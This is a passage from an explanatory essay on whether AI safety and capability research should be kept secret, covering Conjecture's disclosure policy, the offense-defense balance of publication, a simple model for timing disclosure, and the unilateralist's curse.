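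Conjecture listed several drawbacks of its own secrecy. Teams may duplicate each other's projects, managers have more trouble checking whether people are doing useful work, and researchers get less help from colleagues. Conjecture also thought that almost all ideas are valuable mainly because they help other people think, so keeping them private wastes most of their value.

Secrecy also gives power to those who know the secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how staff at the American magazine The Progressive pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite decide policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that publishing might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the benefit outweighed that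 risk. An AI company that alone knows what its model can do has some of the same power, since legislators who want to regulate the model must rely on the company's description of it.

### How much research should stay secret?

Conjecture tried to keep dangerous ideas from leaking while still letting people work on them. It labelled every project secret, private or public:

- Only people on a written list could know about a secret project.
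- Chosen groups, such as another safety organisation, could know about a private one.
- Anyone could know about a public one.

Any employee could ask for a new project to start out secret, and the executive in charge of the policy had to justify refusing. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job.

The company kept the lists short because secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability k, the chance that all of them do is k^n. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if k is 99%, 21% if k is 95%, and 4% if k is 90%.

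The policy also asked staff to admit, if asked directly, that they were withholding information, and to explain why. This is better than lying, but it has the problem Bostrom described, because a rival can infer from the admission that there is something worth looking for.

Some people in the safety community would go much further and stop publishing almost all ideas about AI. They argue that far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so an idea that could serve either purpose will mostly serve the first. On this view, a paper should be published only if it helps safety researchers more than it helps everyone else, and even research into how models work internally often doesn't. They apply the same standard to ideas that are already public, because most people haven't noticed them and a new article will bring them to more people's attention.

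Critics reply that this overrates lone discoverers. Most sciences advance because many people build on each other's results. A small circle of trusted researchers is unlikely to have most of the ideas that AI safety needs, and its secrecy keeps out newcomers who might have the rest. Albert Einstein was working in a patent office when he made his early discoveries, and he could hardly have made them if a few professors had kept the latest physics to themselves. Critics also doubt that an untested idea helps a rival much, because laboratories already have more ideas than they can try and don't know which ones work.

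The critics' account of science has exceptions. Claude Shannon seems to have worked out most of information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, before anyone else was close, though people still argue about how long the field would have taken without him. Even when many people do the work, a single insight sometimes makes it possible.

Critics of secrecy have the better case on general ideas. Academics independently reached the ideas that GCHQ and IBM had kept secret, so withholding an idea often delays it by only some years, and safety researchers can't use it in the meantime. Secrecy can be more useful for tested results. Fermi's measurement of carbon, for example, was worth hiding because a rival had tried the same measurement and got it wrong. A sensible policy would let people publish speculation and explanations fairly freely, but would withhold proven methods that could save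 a rival months of experiments.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge a particular publication. It helps attackers only if they can understand and apply the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have discovered it or learned it from each other. Publication therefore helps moderately skilled attackers most, because they can use a result but couldn't have found it themselves.

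How much defenders gain depends on whether they already had the knowledge, how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. These factors can differ widely from one danger to another.

| Question | A flaw in a web browser | Convincing machine-written propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find out anyway? | Often, since they can search the same code | Skilled groups probably would, amateurs later |
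| Who starts working on a solution? | The browser's maker | Researchers who build detectors |
| Is there a good solution? | Usually, a change to the code | Only a partial one, since detectors make mistakes |
| Can the solution reach everyone? | Mostly, through automatic updates | No, because readers can't install an update |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people debating the publication of AI research borrowed their ideas from computer security, where disclosing flaws often favours defenders. They warn against assuming the same for AI. Many misuses of AI exploit people's trust or an institution's habits, which are harder to fix than software.

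Since then, AI has also made disclosure riskier within computer security. Models such as GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into a working attack, so publishing one now helps moderately skilled attackers much more than it did in 2019. The answers in the browser column still favour disclosure, but only for people who install updates quickly.

Shevlane and Dafoe also count accountability as a benefit of openness, because outsiders can object to research only if they know about it. Accountability usually doesn't require publishing the technical details. For example, the public doesn't need to see any exploits to debate whether a company should build a model that writes them.

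### A rule for deciding

A simple rule can turn these considerations into a decision. Suppose a capability will become public in 12 months if its holders stay silent, and *a* months sooner if they speak now. Defences take 18 months to build, and defenders can start only when they know about the capability. The chance that they can build the defences at all is *d*.

Under silence, defenders start in month 12 and finish in month 30, so the public is exposed for 18 months. If the holders speak, the capability arrives in month 12 − a and the defences are ready in month 18, an exposure of 6 + a months. Speaking therefore saves 12 − a months if defences are possible. If they aren't, the exposure never ends in either case, and speaking only makes it start a months sooner. The expected saving is

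d(12 − a) − (1 − d)a = 12d − a,

so speaking shortens the expected exposure when a is less than 12d. If d is 0.5, it pays as long as it brings the spread forward by less than six months. If d is 0, it never pays.

The defences take 18 months to build whenever the work begins, so that time cancels out and the comparison depends on how much earlier the work begins. Changing the assumptions can lower the threshold considerably.

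| Change to the example | With d = 0.5, speaking pays if a is below |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Defenders would have started in month 8 anyway | 4 months |
| There is a 50% chance that defenders ignore the warning until the capability is public | 4 months |
| A month of exposure does three times as much harm if no defence is possible | 3 months |
| The capability will spread in 5 months instead of 12 | 2.5 months |

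The last change is realistic, since an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview's browser exploits in under five months. Defenders could also realistically ignore the warning, because people often accept that a danger is real without doing what the speaker recommends.

The rule doesn't apply when defences are quick to build. If they take six months instead of 18, the holders have no reason to speak immediately. They can wait until about month 6, or slightly earlier to allow for the faster spread, and the defences will still be ready in time.

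The rule fails most badly if the capability might never have spread. Take a to be 3 and d to be 0.5, and count exposure over five years. If the capability was going to spread in a year anyway, speaking reduces exposure by an average of three months. But if silence would have kept it secret for all five years, and speaking causes it to spread after nine months, the public is exposed for 9 months if defences are possible and 51 if they aren't. Silence would have avoided this exposure, which averages 30 months. Speaking is therefore the worse choice if the chance that silence would have kept the capability secret for all five years is above 3/33, or about 9%.

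For a hacking skill that several companies are pursuing, the chance is probably below 9%. It may be well above that for an obscure idea that nobody else is looking for, especially since secrets last longer than the known cases suggest.

Nobody can measure a. Al-Zawahiri's email suggests that warnings can speed up an attacker, but not by how many months, so anyone using the rule should try several values. In the original example with d at 0.5, speaking is the better choice whether a is one month or five, so the holders don't need an exact figure. If two plausible values of a lead to different decisions, the rule can't determine which decision is right.

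### Ten people with the same secret

Several people usually know about a restricted capability, and each may apply the rule with different estimates of the costs and benefits. If any one of them can disclose it alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose disclosure would in fact be harmful, and each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them discloses is

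1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to speak early, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is true even if all ten are careful and want what is best for everyone.

The 65% figure is right only if the mistakes are independent, and colleagues who read the same documents will often make the same ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten are wrong together, and each person also makes enough independent mistakes to bring their total chance of being wrong to 10%. The chance of disclosure is then about 45%, and it would be 10% if all ten always made the same judgment.

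In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an enormously powerful explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat.

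Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person in such a situation should imagine being the only one in favour of acting, because that is when the decision makes a difference. In one of their models, the true value of an action and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, and an action with a value of zero is neither good nor bad. Each person should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

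Few people could do that calculation for a real secret, so a majority vote is more practical. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. But a vote does little about shared mistakes. In the example with a 5% chance of everyone being wrong together, it would still fail about 5% of the time. When people can't hold a vote, perhaps because they don't know who else has the secret, each can try to guess its result.

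Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of collective restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. In the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse.

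The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block disclosure, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Conjecture required every member of a private project to agree before making it public. If ten members each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging harmless research dangerous, the group would have a 65% chance of suppressing it. Conjecture said its policy leaned towards caution, so it may have considered this risk acceptable.

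Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and the withholding of money and promotion already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that people already understand its harms.

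The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. An employee who suspects a company of hiding a danger to protect its sales has little reason to treat ten executives' preference for silence as ten honest judgements. The curse is a better argument against a lone researcher publishing a dangerous method than against an employee reporting a danger to a regulator.

### Consultation, early warning for defenders and deadlines

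A researcher who consults a few people privately is less likely to misjudge a disclosure, but more people then know the secret. If the researcher follows the majority view of three outsiders, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 10% to about 3%. But if each outsider has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, there is a 14% chance that at least one leaks it. If each has a 99% chance, the risk of a leak falls to 3%. It is therefore best to ask only a few discreet people, preferably ones who don't work together, because close colleagues tend to share assumptions.

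Conjecture planned to require approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders before making private information public. Individual researchers may have nobody suitable to ask. *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* (an informal word for ideas that are dangerous if they spread) criticizes the lack of a good platform for showing a risky post only to selected readers. Its author was sending unlisted posts to a handful of acquaintances instead. A single list of trusted people wouldn't be enough, since someone might be a suitable reader for one post but not another.

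Telling defenders first lets them start work without alerting everyone else. Computer security researchers commonly tell the maker of a flawed program before they tell the public, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe. If the defenders keep the secret, this keeps a in the rule close to zero while defence still begins early, so it is better than both silence and a public announcement. How much it helps depends on how fast the defenders can finish.

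But warning defenders only works if someone is able to fix the weakness. Mozilla can fix flaws in Firefox, but nobody is responsible for making people less likely to believe a well-written lie. Whoever chooses which defenders to warn also decides who stays unprotected. Project Glasswing, for example, left out many small software projects.

A fixed deadline limits the defenders' power to delay publication. The researcher tells the defenders, sets a date and publishes on that date whether or not they have finished, so outsiders can eventually check what happened. If a group agrees on the date in advance and everyone keeps to the agreement, its most optimistic member is also less able to decide alone.

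The drawback of a fixed disclosure deadline is that it arrives even if no defence exists. People can avoid an unfixed browser flaw by switching browsers, but if nobody can defend against a capability, publishing the method on schedule would only help attackers. In that case, it would be safer to set a date on which an outside panel must review whether the method should stay secret, and to make the panel publish its reasons if it extends the secrecy.

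Holders can also disclose only part of what they know, as the maintainers of PHP did when they announced their emergency fix before releasing it. An AI developer could announce what a model can do and who needs to prepare, while withholding the method. This wouldn't remove the attention hazard, because al-Zawahiri was responding to general expressions of concern, not to instructions. When only a few organisations can act on a danger, as with hospitals that need to stock medicines, holders can warn them directly before saying anything on television.
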